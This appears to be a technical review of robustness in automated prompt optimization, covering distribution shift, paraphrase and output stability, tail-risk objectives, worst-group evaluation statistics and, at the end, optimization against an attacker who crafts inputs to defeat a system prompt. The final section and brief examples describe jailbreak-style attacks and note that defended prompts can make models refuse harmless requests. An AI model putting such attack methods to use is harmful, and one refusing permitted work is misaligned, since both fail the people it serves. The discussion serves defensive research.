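Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a prompt tuned on one group of inputs works on another. They ran APE with GPT-3.5 on 16 datasets from six kinds of task, then tried each prompt on the other datasets for the same kind of task.

Some prompts transferred poorly to new data. Those tuned on Yelp reviews classified 78.4% of Flipkart product reviews correctly, compared with 85.1% for prompts tuned on Flipkart. The largest gap was on DROP, a reading test in which some answers are numbers and others are pieces of text. Prompts tuned on the number questions scored 20.1 on the text questions, while prompts tuned on the text questions scored 63.1. The wording of one number prompt may explain the gap, since it gave the output format as "a numerical value", which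 doesn't fit a question whose answer is a name. The best prompt from the text questions specified "a single word or phrase", and prompts tuned on that group scored 57.7 on the number questions, higher than the 51.9 for prompts tuned on the number questions themselves.

Other shifts lowered scores only slightly. Prompts tuned on MNLI did almost as well on ANLI, a dataset written to fool models, as prompts tuned on ANLI itself (45.4% versus 46.0%), though both scores are poor.

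The remedy that Li, Wang and colleagues propose is Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO). It is for a developer who has labelled examples from a source group and only unlabelled inputs from a target group. GPO works in three steps:

1. Split the labelled source examples into six parts and have a language model write one prompt from each.
2. Label every target input with all six prompts. Keep the majority label only if enough prompts agree (five of six for reviews and commonsense questions, two of six for DROP).
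3. Mix the two groups in equal numbers, repeating target examples if necessary, and run APE on the mixture.

In its last step, GPO gives each group half the weight and maximizes the average, so it protects the target group with fixed weights and uses no adversary.

| Source → target | Source: APE | Source: GPO | Target: APE | Target: GPO | Target: APE with true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
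| Yelp → Flipkart reviews | 79.7 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA → OpenbookQA (commonsense questions) | 75.6 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| DROP numbers → DROP text | 51.9 | 52.2 | 20.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

GPO raised all three target scores and barely lowered the source groups' scores. The lower score in each pair rose by 0.7, 5.5 and 7.6 points. The 0.7-point gain is small enough to be noise. The commonsense gain is more convincing, though most of it didn't require labels, since a simpler method that only showed the unlabelled questions to the model writing the prompts reached 77.5 on OpenbookQA.

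On DROP, only 3.7% of the labels that GPO gave the text questions were correct. All six labelling prompts came from number questions, so they could easily produce the same wrong number. A plain human-written prompt scored 37.1 on the text questions, well above GPO's 27.7. Agreement among prompts is weak evidence that a label is correct if they all tend to make the same mistakes. Six prompts written from ordinary traffic might all label a disguised request for a poison recipe as a chemistry question, and GPO would then treat that label as correct.

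### How DRO-InstructZero searches

DRO-InstructZero (Li, 2025) does have an adversary. It extends InstructZero, which searches over soft prompts instead of editing text. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that a language model accepts in place of words.

Here the list has ten numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into an input for Vicuna, an open-weight model. Vicuna also receives five solved examples and writes an instruction in ordinary language. ChatGPT follows the instruction on 20 validation examples, and the score is the share of its answers that exactly match the correct ones.

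Bayesian optimization decides which soft prompt to try next. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far. For an untested soft prompt $z$ and a task $t$, this model predicts a mean score $\mu_t(z)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(z)$, and the search adds them into an optimistic estimate,

$$u_t(z) = \mu_t(z) + b\,\sigma_t(z),$$

where $b$ sets how much the search favours soft prompts it knows little about. InstructZero optimizes one task at a time. DRO-InstructZero takes two tasks together and lets an adversary choose the weight $w_t$ on each. In outline, it looks for

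$$\max_z\;\min_{w:\,\mathrm{dist}(w,\,w_{\text{ref}})\le 0.1}\;\sum_t w_t\,u_t(z),$$

with reference weights $w_{\text{ref}}$ that start out equal.

Suppose the adversary can move a tenth of the total weight, from 50:50 to 60:40. One soft prompt has estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 on the two tasks, and another has 0.55 on both. The first has the higher equal-weight average, at 0.60. With 60% of the weight on its weaker task, its average drops to 0.54, below the second prompt's 0.55, so the search tries the second one.

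This adversary is very limited because it reweights only whole tasks. Each task enters the calculation only through its mean over 20 examples, so a rare kind of request within a task gets no extra weight. The theorem on 0-1 loss covers reweighting within a single task, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from reweighting across tasks, which act as predefined groups.

For each task, the algorithm returns the instruction with the highest average validation score among all those it tried, so the adversary doesn't affect the final choice either. GEPA similarly uses its frontier to guide the search but selects the final prompt by an average score.

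### The evidence for DRO-InstructZero

The figures in the paper's abstract don't match those in its per-task table. In the abstract, accuracy on the task of making sentences more formal rises from 61.3% to about 85–90%, but in the table it rises from 63% to 68%. The abstract also reports a gain of about 25 points on debugging, where the table shows a rise from 50% to 60%.

The larger figures supposedly come from tests on shifted inputs, but the paper doesn't explain how the inputs were shifted. A table comparing search rules on ordinary and shifted inputs omits ordinary-input accuracy for every method, and omits all accuracy figures for one of the two baselines. A version without Bayesian optimization reportedly did worse, but the paper gives no figures for this either. The paper is also inconsistent about basic details, describing a KL ball in one place and a Wasserstein ball in another,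 and 24 tasks in one place and 32 in another. The headline gains therefore can't be used as evidence.

In the per-task table, mean accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 tasks better, eight unchanged and six worse. Translation from English into three other languages improved by 11.3 points on average, but accuracy fell from 89% to 78% on antonyms and from 48% to 38% on object counting.

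If the adversary had worked as intended, the weakest tasks should have gained the most. They barely moved:

| | InstructZero | DRO-InstructZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 32 tasks | 71.9% | 75.6% |
| Lowest task | 15% | 15% |
| Mean of each method's eight lowest tasks | 34.0% | 33.1% |
| Mean of the eight tasks on which InstructZero was weakest | 34.0% | 34.4% |

Four of InstructZero's eight weakest tasks improved and four got worse. The other 24 tasks gained 4.7 points on average. The table has no error bars, so changes on single tasks may be noise, but overall the average improved with no sign of a better worst case across tasks. The results don't measure performance on the worst inputs within a task.

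This isn't strong evidence that DRO fails for prompts. Li didn't test a search that allows larger shifts, uses more than two tasks at a time and chooses the final prompt by its worst-group score. Such a search might do better.

### Protection against rewording the prompt

A prompt can also fail because someone rewrites it. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, call a prompt sharp if small changes of wording cause large drops in performance. Their objective is to find

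$$\min_{p}\;\max_{p'\in B(p)}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\ell(p',x)],$$

where $B(p)$ is a set of paraphrases that keep the prompt's meaning. The worst case here is over wordings of the instruction, while the loss over requests is still an average. In the running example, if every paraphrase of prompt A or B behaves just like the original, this objective selects A. It has no objection to a prompt that fails on the same 60 hazardous requests under every wording.

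Their optimizer, TARE, repeats four steps:

1. Have a language model write three paraphrases of the current prompt, run them on a batch of three examples, and keep the worst.
2. Show a second model the current prompt, its worst paraphrase and feedback on the failures, and ask for a revision.
3. Write three new paraphrases each for the current prompt and the revision, and prefer whichever has the better worst paraphrase.
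4. Accept the change only if the new prompt's worst paraphrase also does better on a validation set.

Each round tests nine paraphrases on the batch, before any validation, so the search takes several times as much compute as one that tests each prompt once. A variant called ATARE first divides the prompt into constraints, method and style. It changes constraints such as the output format only slightly and rewrites the style freely.

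Wan and colleagues compared TARE and ATARE with TextGrad on three reasoning tasks and GSM8K, using five task models and two optimizer models. Neither version scored below TextGrad in any of the 40 settings. TARE gained 2.6 points on average and ATARE 3.6, with the largest gains on the weaker models. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, ATARE raised Llama 3 8B from 55.5% to 67.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed at 99%.

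So the worst-paraphrase objective didn't reduce average accuracy here. Whether it made the prompts more robust is less clear, because all these scores are for the final prompt as written. Wan and colleagues say that their prompts keep their accuracy when paraphrased, but they don't report paraphrased scores for either their own prompts or TextGrad's. It would be easy to test this directly by paraphrasing each final prompt, say, 20 times and comparing the lowest scores.

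The problem may also be smaller with more capable models. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that capable models are often insensitive to minor rewording if the intent stays the same. In its test, paraphrasing a prompt optimizer's instructions hardly changed the optimizer's results on five reasoning tasks. Those instructions were for writing prompts, so the finding may not hold for a system prompt that has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

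### Stability and its cost in accuracy

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* does measure behaviour under rewording. It uses the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a paraphrase replaces the original prompt, averaged over three paraphrases. The optimizer shows a language model the wrong and unstable answers, asks for new prompts, and keeps the one with the highest

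$$J(p) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\cdot\text{accuracy}(p) - \lambda_{\text{stab}}\cdot\text{flip rate}(p).$$

The experiment compared prompt search that optimized accuracy alone with prompt search that weighted accuracy and stability equally. The three tasks were judging whether a patient's chart supports an instruction, judging whether a model's answer about a chart is correct, and identifying the subtype of multiple sclerosis (MS) in a doctor's notes. Each figure below is the mean of three runs on 50 examples.

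| Task | Model | Flip rate: accuracy only → joint | Accuracy: accuracy only → joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart supports instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8% → 4.7% | 82.7% → 78.7% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 30.9% → 3.6% | 63.3% → 52.7% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 24.9% → 24.2% | 65.3% → 64.7% |
| Answer is correct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9% → 1.8% | 68.0% → 65.3% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 22.9% → 16.9% | 60.7% → 57.3% |
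| | GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3% → 26.2% | 58.0% → 53.3% |
| MS subtype | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.3% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 84.0% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 22.0% → 19.6% | 76.7% → 68.0% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1% → 15.6% | 87.3% → 88.0% |

The stability term lowered the flip rate in eight of nine settings, but accuracy fell in seven. On average, the flip rate dropped from 20.8% to 13.4% and accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%. With 50 examples, one answer changes a result by two percentage points, so many of the differences within individual settings are weak evidence. The scores also seem to come from the same examples that guided the search, which would make both methods look better than they are.

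The most worrying result is Llama-4 Maverick's on the first task. Its flip rate fell by 27 points, the largest improvement in stability, but its accuracy fell to 52.7% on a yes-or-no question. A prompt that makes the model answer "yes" every time has a flip rate of zero, and the search may have moved some way towards a prompt like that. The published figures don't show whether this happened, because they don't include how often the model gave each answer. A safety optimizer would have the same weakness, since a prompt that makes a model comply with everything is perfectly stable.

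The paper describes the link between stability and patient safety as indirect. A lower flip rate would help a hospital whose staff keep adjusting a shared prompt, because results from one version would carry over better to the next, but the answers could still be wrong.

Answers can also vary when the prompt stays exactly the same. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability Matters*, run a prompt $N$ times, convert each output into a vector that represents its meaning, and compute the average similarity over all pairs:

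$$S(p) = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between outputs $i$ and $j$. If $S(p)$ is below a threshold, a reviewing model finds the unstable part of the prompt, such as the role or the task description, and rewrites it until $S(p)$ reaches the threshold. Chen and colleagues report that their system, which runs several GPT-4o agents, improved accuracy and consistency.

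But an average over pairs can hide a rare bad output. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in nearly identical words nine times out of ten and complies once. Only nine of the 45 pairs include the harmful answer. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.4 and the rest have 1, the prompt still scores 0.88, while a prompt that produces ten identical harmful answers scores 1.

### Evidence from searching for programs

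The clearest comparison of average and tail objectives comes from a related kind of search, in which a language model writes programs instead of prompts. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, November 2026) introduced TAILOR, which searches for heuristics, short rules in code that schedule jobs or share out computing resources. Failures of these heuristics waste capacity instead of harming anyone, but the search loop is much like a prompt optimizer's.

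One problem is to admit requests to a group of graphics processors with limited capacity. Requests arrive one at a time, and the program accepts or rejects each one without knowing how many more will come. The baseline accepts them in order of arrival. TAILOR scores a new program $H'$ by the difference in cost from the baseline $H$ on the same workload $I$,

$$\Delta(I) = H'(I) - H(I),$$

and minimizes the CVaR of $\Delta$, its mean over the worst 5% of workloads. Comparing the two programs on the same workload matters because some workloads are expensive for any program, and a high cost alone doesn't show that the new rule is bad.

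Karimi and colleagues changed the objective while keeping the model (Claude Opus 5), search method and budget fixed. They ran each search five times and tested the resulting programs on later days of real traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| What the search optimized | Mean gain over the baseline | Streams on which it lost to the baseline | Mean gain on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
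| Mean cost | 25.7% | 6.4% | −7.4% |
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean difference, with hard streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 99th percentile of the difference | 8.7% | under 0.01% | 4.6% |
| CVaR of the difference (TAILOR) | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% |

The programs optimized for the mean turned away low-value requests to save capacity for better ones. This worked well on long streams, but on short streams the better requests never came and capacity went unused. The CVaR programs limited how many requests they rejected early on, which nearly eliminated losses to the baseline but also removed more than half of the average gain.

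Adding hard streams to the training data while still ranking by the mean worsened tail performance. Adding hazardous requests to a prompt optimizer's validation set could fail in the same way if those requests carry too little weight.

Optimizing for robustness didn't always reduce average performance. When packing virtual machines onto servers, the programs optimized for CVaR had a 14% larger mean gain than those optimized for the mean, and when choosing server locations, their mean gain was 7.8% compared with 4.7%. A perfect search for the best mean would have found programs with a mean at least as high, so the tail objective must have led the imperfect search to better programs, though it is unclear why.

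Karimi and colleagues also tried feedback from the single worst case that a tool could find on small instances. On one packing problem, the resulting programs did worse than the baseline on 11% of larger workloads, compared with 0.08% for CVaR. The worst case found on small instances did not represent the worst cases on larger workloads well.

### Certified gains and whether they carry over to prompts

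A negative CVaR of $\Delta$ guarantees two things. The average also improves, because the mean over all workloads can't exceed the mean over the worst ones. And since the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(H'-\mathrm{OPT}) - \mathrm{CVaR}(H-\mathrm{OPT}) \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}(H'-H),$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the lowest possible cost. The new program is then closer to the optimum in its own worst 5% than the baseline is in its worst 5%, and nobody has to compute the optimum.

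A sample can miss rare losses, so TAILOR tests the finished program on about 28,000 fresh workloads and computes an upper bound on the true CVaR:

$$U = \frac{(\beta-\varepsilon)\,\widehat{C} + \varepsilon M}{\beta}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is 5%, $n$ is the number of workloads, $\delta$ is the 1% chance of error, $\widehat{C}$ is the sample mean of $\Delta$ over the worst fraction $\beta-\varepsilon$, and $M$ is the most the program could lose to the baseline. With these numbers $\varepsilon$ is about 0.9%, so the bound in effect assumes that the program does as badly as possible on 0.9% of all workloads. If $U$ is still negative, TAILOR certifies the program.

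It certified 24 of 35 runs, with at least two on each of six problems and none on the seventh. For virtual machine packing, Karimi and colleagues could test every workload and needed no bound. The 99% confidence applies to each program separately, and only for workloads from the same distribution. The certificate covers only cost. Many certified programs for choosing server locations exceeded their time limit on new workloads, although the search had rejected programs that exceeded it in training.

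None of the 150 runs with GPT-4o-mini received a certificate. With stronger models, the differences between most search methods shrank, but the choice of objective still had a large effect. The same may well be true of prompt optimizers, though nobody has shown it with a comparison this careful.

TAILOR's objective would work badly if each response were scored only as right or wrong. A new prompt can't improve on a request the seed prompt already handles correctly, so $\Delta$ is at least zero there. If the seed handles 5% or more of requests correctly, as any usable prompt does, the mean over the worst 5% can never be negative. No prompt could then earn a certificate or score better than the seed, which scores exactly zero.

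In the running example, suppose prompt A is the seed. B fails at least 198 ordinary requests that A handles, so its mean $\Delta$ over the worst 500 of the 10,000 requests is at least 0.40. The optimizer would keep A and its 60 hazardous failures. Giving each hazardous mistake a loss of 3 wouldn't help, because B's improvements on those requests never enter the worst 5%. Comparing prompts with a baseline in this way protects whatever already works, which doesn't include dangerous requests that the seed prompt mishandles.

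## How far a measured worst-group gain can be trusted

Research on group robustness usually judges a prompt optimizer by the worst-group accuracy of its best prompt minus that of the seed prompt. Marchenko and Somov found that this difference can overstate or understate the improvement for the group that fared worst under the seed prompt. Even a gain that passes their statistical tests may hold for only one model.

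### The experiment

The three benchmarks each have a yes-or-no question and known groups. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the "yes" and "no" examples.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this comment toxic? | Does one sentence contradict the other? | Is this comment toxic? |
| Groups | 8 identities that comments mention | 10 genres | 6 languages |
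| Test examples | 3,584 | 4,991 | 2,907 |
| Optimized prompts | 25 | 22 | 9 |
| One-line edits of the seed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Worst group under the seed | comments mentioning white people (66.5%) | a genre called "verbatim" (83.8%) | Amharic (72.1%) |

The task model was Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. APE, EvoPrompt and GEPA generated prompts for all three benchmarks, and ProTeGi generated prompts for the two toxicity tasks. GPO also generated prompts for CivilComments, as did PRIME, an evolutionary optimizer that chooses some of its own training examples.

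The one-line edits serve as controls. The seed prompt for toxicity ends with a rule to prefer "non-toxic" when unsure, unless abusive intent is clear. Each edit replaces only that rule, for example with an instruction to answer "toxic" only if the probability is at least 70%, so it mainly changes how readily the model flags a comment. With the edits included, the pools contain 36, 33 and 20 prompts.

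Marchenko and Somov measured uncertainty with a paired bootstrap. They drew 4,000 new test sets from the original, each the same size and with repeats allowed, and scored the seed and every other prompt on each one. The spread of a prompt's gains over the seed shows how much its result depends on which examples happened to be in the test. Comparing prompts on the same draw cancels much of the variation, because easy and hard examples affect both prompts alike.

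### Picking the best prompt

Write $\hat{A}_g(p)$ for the measured accuracy of prompt $p$ on group $g$, and $p_0$ for the seed. The reported gain is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\max} = \max_{i \le N}\Big[\min_g \hat{A}_g(p_i) - \min_g \hat{A}_g(p_0)\Big].$$

It involves two selections, the best of $N$ prompts and the worst of several groups, and both use noisy measurements.

If 36 prompts were all exactly as good as the seed and the errors in their measured gains were independent, the best of them would still appear about 2.1 standard errors better on average, because that is the expected maximum of 36 standard normal draws. A typical standard error on CivilComments was about 1.3 points, so luck alone would produce an apparent gain of about 2.7 points.

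Economists know this problem from forecasting. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares it to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this with only the people who received the correct prediction. After several rounds, the remaining readers have seen only correct predictions. White's Reality Check tests whether the best of many models beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain, given how many models were tried.

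Marchenko and Somov apply the test to prompts. In each bootstrap draw, they take each prompt's gain, subtract its gain on the real test set, and record the largest result. The subtraction makes every prompt equal to the seed on average, so the mean of these maxima is the chance baseline. This method also accounts for prompts that tend to succeed and fail on the same examples. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 33 MultiNLI prompts would gain about 2.1 points by chance, but the bootstrap gives 1.4.

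### Picking the worst group

The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If eight groups all have a true accuracy of 90% and the test has 50 examples of each, the lowest score will be about 84% on average. With 400 examples of each, it will be about 88%. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures overstate the gap between groups for this reason, especially when some groups are small. In an income dataset, the usual measures indicated significant differences in a model's performance between groups, but these were no longer significant after correcting for noise.

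This bias partly cancels out when measuring a gain in the worst-group score, because the seed prompt's worst score is also too low. The gain is still noisy, because each group contains only a fraction of the test. On all three benchmarks, the chance baseline for worst-group accuracy was about three times the baseline for whole-test accuracy.

### Three benchmarks, three results

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
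|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-group gain, in points | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain by chance | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Gain that chance exceeds 5% of the time | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Probability of a gain this large by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Best gain on the seed's worst group | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

On CivilComments, the best gain was smaller than the average gain expected from luck alone. For 31 of the 36 prompts, accuracy on the worse of the two classes differed significantly from the seed prompt's, but these prompts mostly traded missed toxic comments for false alarms, or the reverse. No prompt significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five significantly reduced it. All these significance results are corrected for testing many prompts.

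The MultiNLI gain was well above what chance would explain. "Verbatim" remained the worst genre under every prompt, so the worst-group gain was an improvement on that same genre.

On multilingual toxicity, two GEPA prompts from runs with different random seeds significantly improved accuracy on Amharic. German then became the worst language, so the improvement on Amharic was not fully visible in the minimum accuracy across languages.

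| Prompt | Amharic | German | Worst language | Gain in the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 72.1% | 77.7% | 72.1% | |
| GEPA, run 1 | 78.2% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 2.4 |
| GEPA, run 2 | 77.6% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 3.4 |

Run 1 improved Amharic by 6.1 points, but the minimum rose by only 2.4. The Amharic gains were significant in both runs, but the gains in the minimum were not. The minimum can never rise by more than the score of the seed prompt's worst group, because that group is still included when the minimum is taken. Run 1's prompt is better for Amharic, but run 2's gives the higher minimum, so the choice between them depends on whom the developer is trying to protect.

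The effect on German deserves attention even though it is not statistically significant after correction for testing six languages. Under run 1's prompt, German accuracy fell by 3.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.2). The share of toxic German comments that the model missed rose from 20.5% to 31.3%, but fewer false alarms partly offset the effect of these misses on balanced accuracy. A content moderator might reasonably reject this prompt.

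### Better discrimination or a different threshold

A model can catch more toxic Amharic comments just by flagging more comments. The one-line edits show how much this alone raises the catch rate. The last column gives $d'$, calculated from the published rates, which is the measure of discrimination that Gupta and Tanwisuth used for system prompts.

| Prompt | False alarms on Amharic | Toxic Amharic comments caught | Balanced accuracy | $d'$ |
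|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15.7% | 59.9% | 72.1% | 1.26 |
| Best one-line edit | 29.8% | 76.1% | 73.1% | 1.24 |
| GEPA, run 1 | 28.6% | 85.0% | 78.2% | 1.60 |

The edit told the model to prefer "toxic" when unsure. The model then caught more toxic comments but also raised more false alarms, which left $d'$ almost unchanged. With GEPA's prompt, it caught nine percentage points more of the toxic comments than with the edit, at nearly the same false-alarm rate, so the prompt made this model better at telling toxic comments from non-toxic ones. This adds to Gupta and Tanwisuth's result, which didn't involve a search for better prompts.

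The comparison with the edits is fair only at similar false-alarm rates. GEPA's second prompt had a false-alarm rate of 34.7%, higher than that of any edit, so its advantage over the edits is an extrapolation.

A shift in the classification threshold can by itself raise some worst-group metrics. The WILDS benchmark, by Koh and colleagues, scores CivilComments by accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label, such as non-toxic comments that mention black people. When Marchenko and Somov applied this metric to their own test set, an APE prompt raised accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning black people by 22 points, but it caught only 60.8% of the toxic ones, down from 82.4%. Balanced accuracy across both groups hardly changed, from 67.7% to 67.9%.

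### More groups make gains harder to detect

A developer who wants to protect every subgroup has good reason to define many of them, but with a fixed number of test examples, more groups mean fewer examples in each. Dividing a test into $k$ equal groups makes the uncertainty in each group's result about $\sqrt{k}$ times as large as for the whole test, so ten groups more than triple it.

Marchenko and Somov isolated this effect by keeping the MultiNLI examples and answers but assigning the examples to groups at random. On the undivided test, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts had significant gains. With ten random groups, typically none did, because the test had become too imprecise to detect the gains, although the average size of the measured differences stayed the same. With the ten real genres, two prompts had significant gains.

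Merging groups restores some precision but can dilute the effect. Merging the eight CivilComments identities into three reduced the average difference between a prompt and the seed from 1.2 points to 0.7, and there were still no significant gains.

The worst group can also be uncertain. On CivilComments, a typical prompt kept the same worst identity in only 47% of bootstrap draws, compared with more than 90% on the other two benchmarks. When the worst group can change from draw to draw, the prompts' errors become less correlated, and the best of many prompts has more chances to score well by luck. This partly explains why the CivilComments chance baseline was so high.

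### Fresh examples

All these results come from test examples that the optimizers never used. The winner's curse would also inflate gains measured on validation examples, because optimizers choose the prompts that score highest on them. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples.

The difference between measured and real gains can be much larger when the starting prompt is already good. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts with 16 validation examples. It appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In separate experiments where models rewrote their own instructions, Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts on 64 examples not used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the estimated gain from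 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still larger than any worst-group gain in the experiments on CivilComments, MultiNLI and multilingual toxicity.

When examples are scarce, repeated splitting can use them more efficiently. It involves choosing a prompt on one half of the data, scoring it on the other half, and averaging the results over many random splits. Marchenko and Somov used this method to check whether the optimizers had discarded better prompts than they returned. On multilingual toxicity, the best candidate in each run's archive looked 2.1 points better than the returned prompt when they chose and scored it on the same examples. With splitting, the difference was −0.1 points.

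*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a related method with confidence intervals. In its experiments, reporting the winning prompt's score overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and optimizer. These figures probably overestimate the effect of luck, because the reference value gives nearly equal weight to all the shortlisted prompts, and some of the winner's lead over such an average may be real.

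### Gains that depend on the model

Four optimized prompts significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's results on the seed prompt's worst group. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma under the seed prompt and did poorly on largely the same groups. The table gives the change in points on the seed prompt's worst group, and asterisks mark the significant changes.

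| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, run 1, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, run 2, Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, "verbatim" | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, "verbatim" | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of the gains on Gemma transferred to the other models. If they had been pure luck, the changes on those models would probably have been near zero rather than significant losses. More plausibly, the search adapted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. The improvement in discrimination on Amharic also disappeared on both other models, where the GEPA prompts did worse than the best edit or the seed.

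Four gains on two tasks are too few to conclude that worst-group gains never transfer. Average gains sometimes transfer between models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) took chess-puzzle prompts optimized for one model and tested them on others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 prompt-model pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

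Other experiments are similarly mixed. In *No Loss, No Gain*, prompts optimized for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped two other models, but less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. *APO-DD* (2026), which studies separating intertwined conversations, reports that some prompts optimized for Qwen3.5-9B did worse than the seed prompt on Gemma-4-12B. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports a more extreme case in grammar correction, where a prompt optimized for Gemini slightly improved Claude's score but cut Qwen3-8B's from 50.74 to 23.64.

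A developer who switches to a new model should therefore repeat the worst-group test, even if average accuracy has not dropped. Repeating it on GPT-4o-mini cost Marchenko and Somov less than $2.50 per benchmark.

### Seven checks

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks before anyone relies on a worst-group gain. The first six need only answers already collected in the experiment.

1. Measure accuracy on the whole test and on the worse of the two classes. This shows whether the prompt changed anything and whether the change was an improvement overall.
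2. Repeat the comparison with random groups. If the result is the same, it probably has little to do with the real groups.
3. Compare the best gain with what chance would give the best of the same number of prompts.
4. Resample the test and count how often the worst group stays the same.
5. Try a different number of groups, and report how wide the uncertainty is for each number.
6. Report the gain on the seed's worst group next to the gain in the minimum.
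7. Run the prompt on another model.

These checks can't replace a clear account of how the winning prompt was chosen. On MultiNLI, 75% of selections led to a significant worst-group gain, but none did when prompts over 300 words were penalized. The best prompt had 554 words, and its penalty was larger than the difference in worst-group accuracy between the best and worst prompts in the pool.

### What the null result leaves open

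The CivilComments test did not detect a gain, but it does not rule one out. The best prompt's interval runs from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.9. Optimized prompts changed the model's answer on about 9% of comments, and the test set had about 400 comments per identity. Under those conditions, a prompt needs a true gain of about four points on a given identity to have an 80% chance of a significant result, even before correcting for testing many prompts. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 1,750 comments per identity.

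The whole-test result is more precise, with a typical margin of less than one point, so a general improvement of several points is unlikely. But it provides little evidence about a gain confined to one identity, because a four-point improvement in one of the nine comment groups (eight identities and a set that mentions none) would raise the overall figure by less than half a point.

The conclusion about multilingual toxicity also depends on how one estimates chance. Before running the optimizers, Marchenko and Somov used the one-line edits to predict that luck would rarely produce a gain above 3.1 points, and the best gain was 3.4. They then recalculated this limit from the optimized prompts, which change about twice as many answers as the edits, and got 4.4. The second limit is better, but they rightly counted their original prediction as a failure.

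It was one of 18 predictions that they registered before collecting the data. Five held, four partly held and nine failed. For example, they expected the worst genre on MultiNLI to change for at least eight of the 22 optimized prompts, but it changed for none. The failures suggest that even people who know this metric well can't easily predict how it will behave on a new task, though they don't invalidate the measurements.

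All three tasks are binary classification, and the three models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. The test sets contain equal numbers of examples from every group, which real traffic rarely does. If a hazardous category had only 100 test requests and the same 9% rate of changed answers, a true gain would have to be about eight points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The 55-point difference between prompts A and B in the running example would be obvious in such a test, but a search that starts from B could lower performance on hazardous requests by several points without anyone noticing.

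## Prompts optimized against an attacker

The tests so far used the same inputs for every prompt. An attacker instead studies how one prompt behaves and writes inputs that exploit its weaknesses. Several optimizers include such an attacker in their search. These optimizers often make known attacks much less successful, but some also make the model refuse many harmless requests.

### The minimax objective

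With an attacker in the search, the goal becomes

$$\min_p\;\Big\{(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_h}\Big[\max_{x'\in A_p(x)}\ell(p,x')\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_b}\big[\ell(p,x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The defender first chooses a prompt $p$. For each harmful request $x$, the attacker then picks the most damaging variant $x'$ from the set $A_p(x)$ of variants it can reach. The second term is the mean loss on harmless requests drawn from $D_b$, weighted by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were zero, a prompt that made the model refuse everything would be optimal.

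In a KL ball or a CVaR, the adversary can only reweight requests already in the sample. Here, the attacker writes new requests that depend on the prompt, so the reweighting theorem doesn't apply, even with 0-1 loss. The inner maximum is 1 if any reachable variant gets through, so the first expectation is the share of harmful requests that the attacker can make succeed. Two prompts that fail on the same number of original requests can differ greatly in this share.

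No program can search all possible texts, so optimizers approximate the objective by alternating between two steps. They search for inputs that defeat the current prompt, then revise the prompt against those inputs, and repeat until they reach a preset limit.

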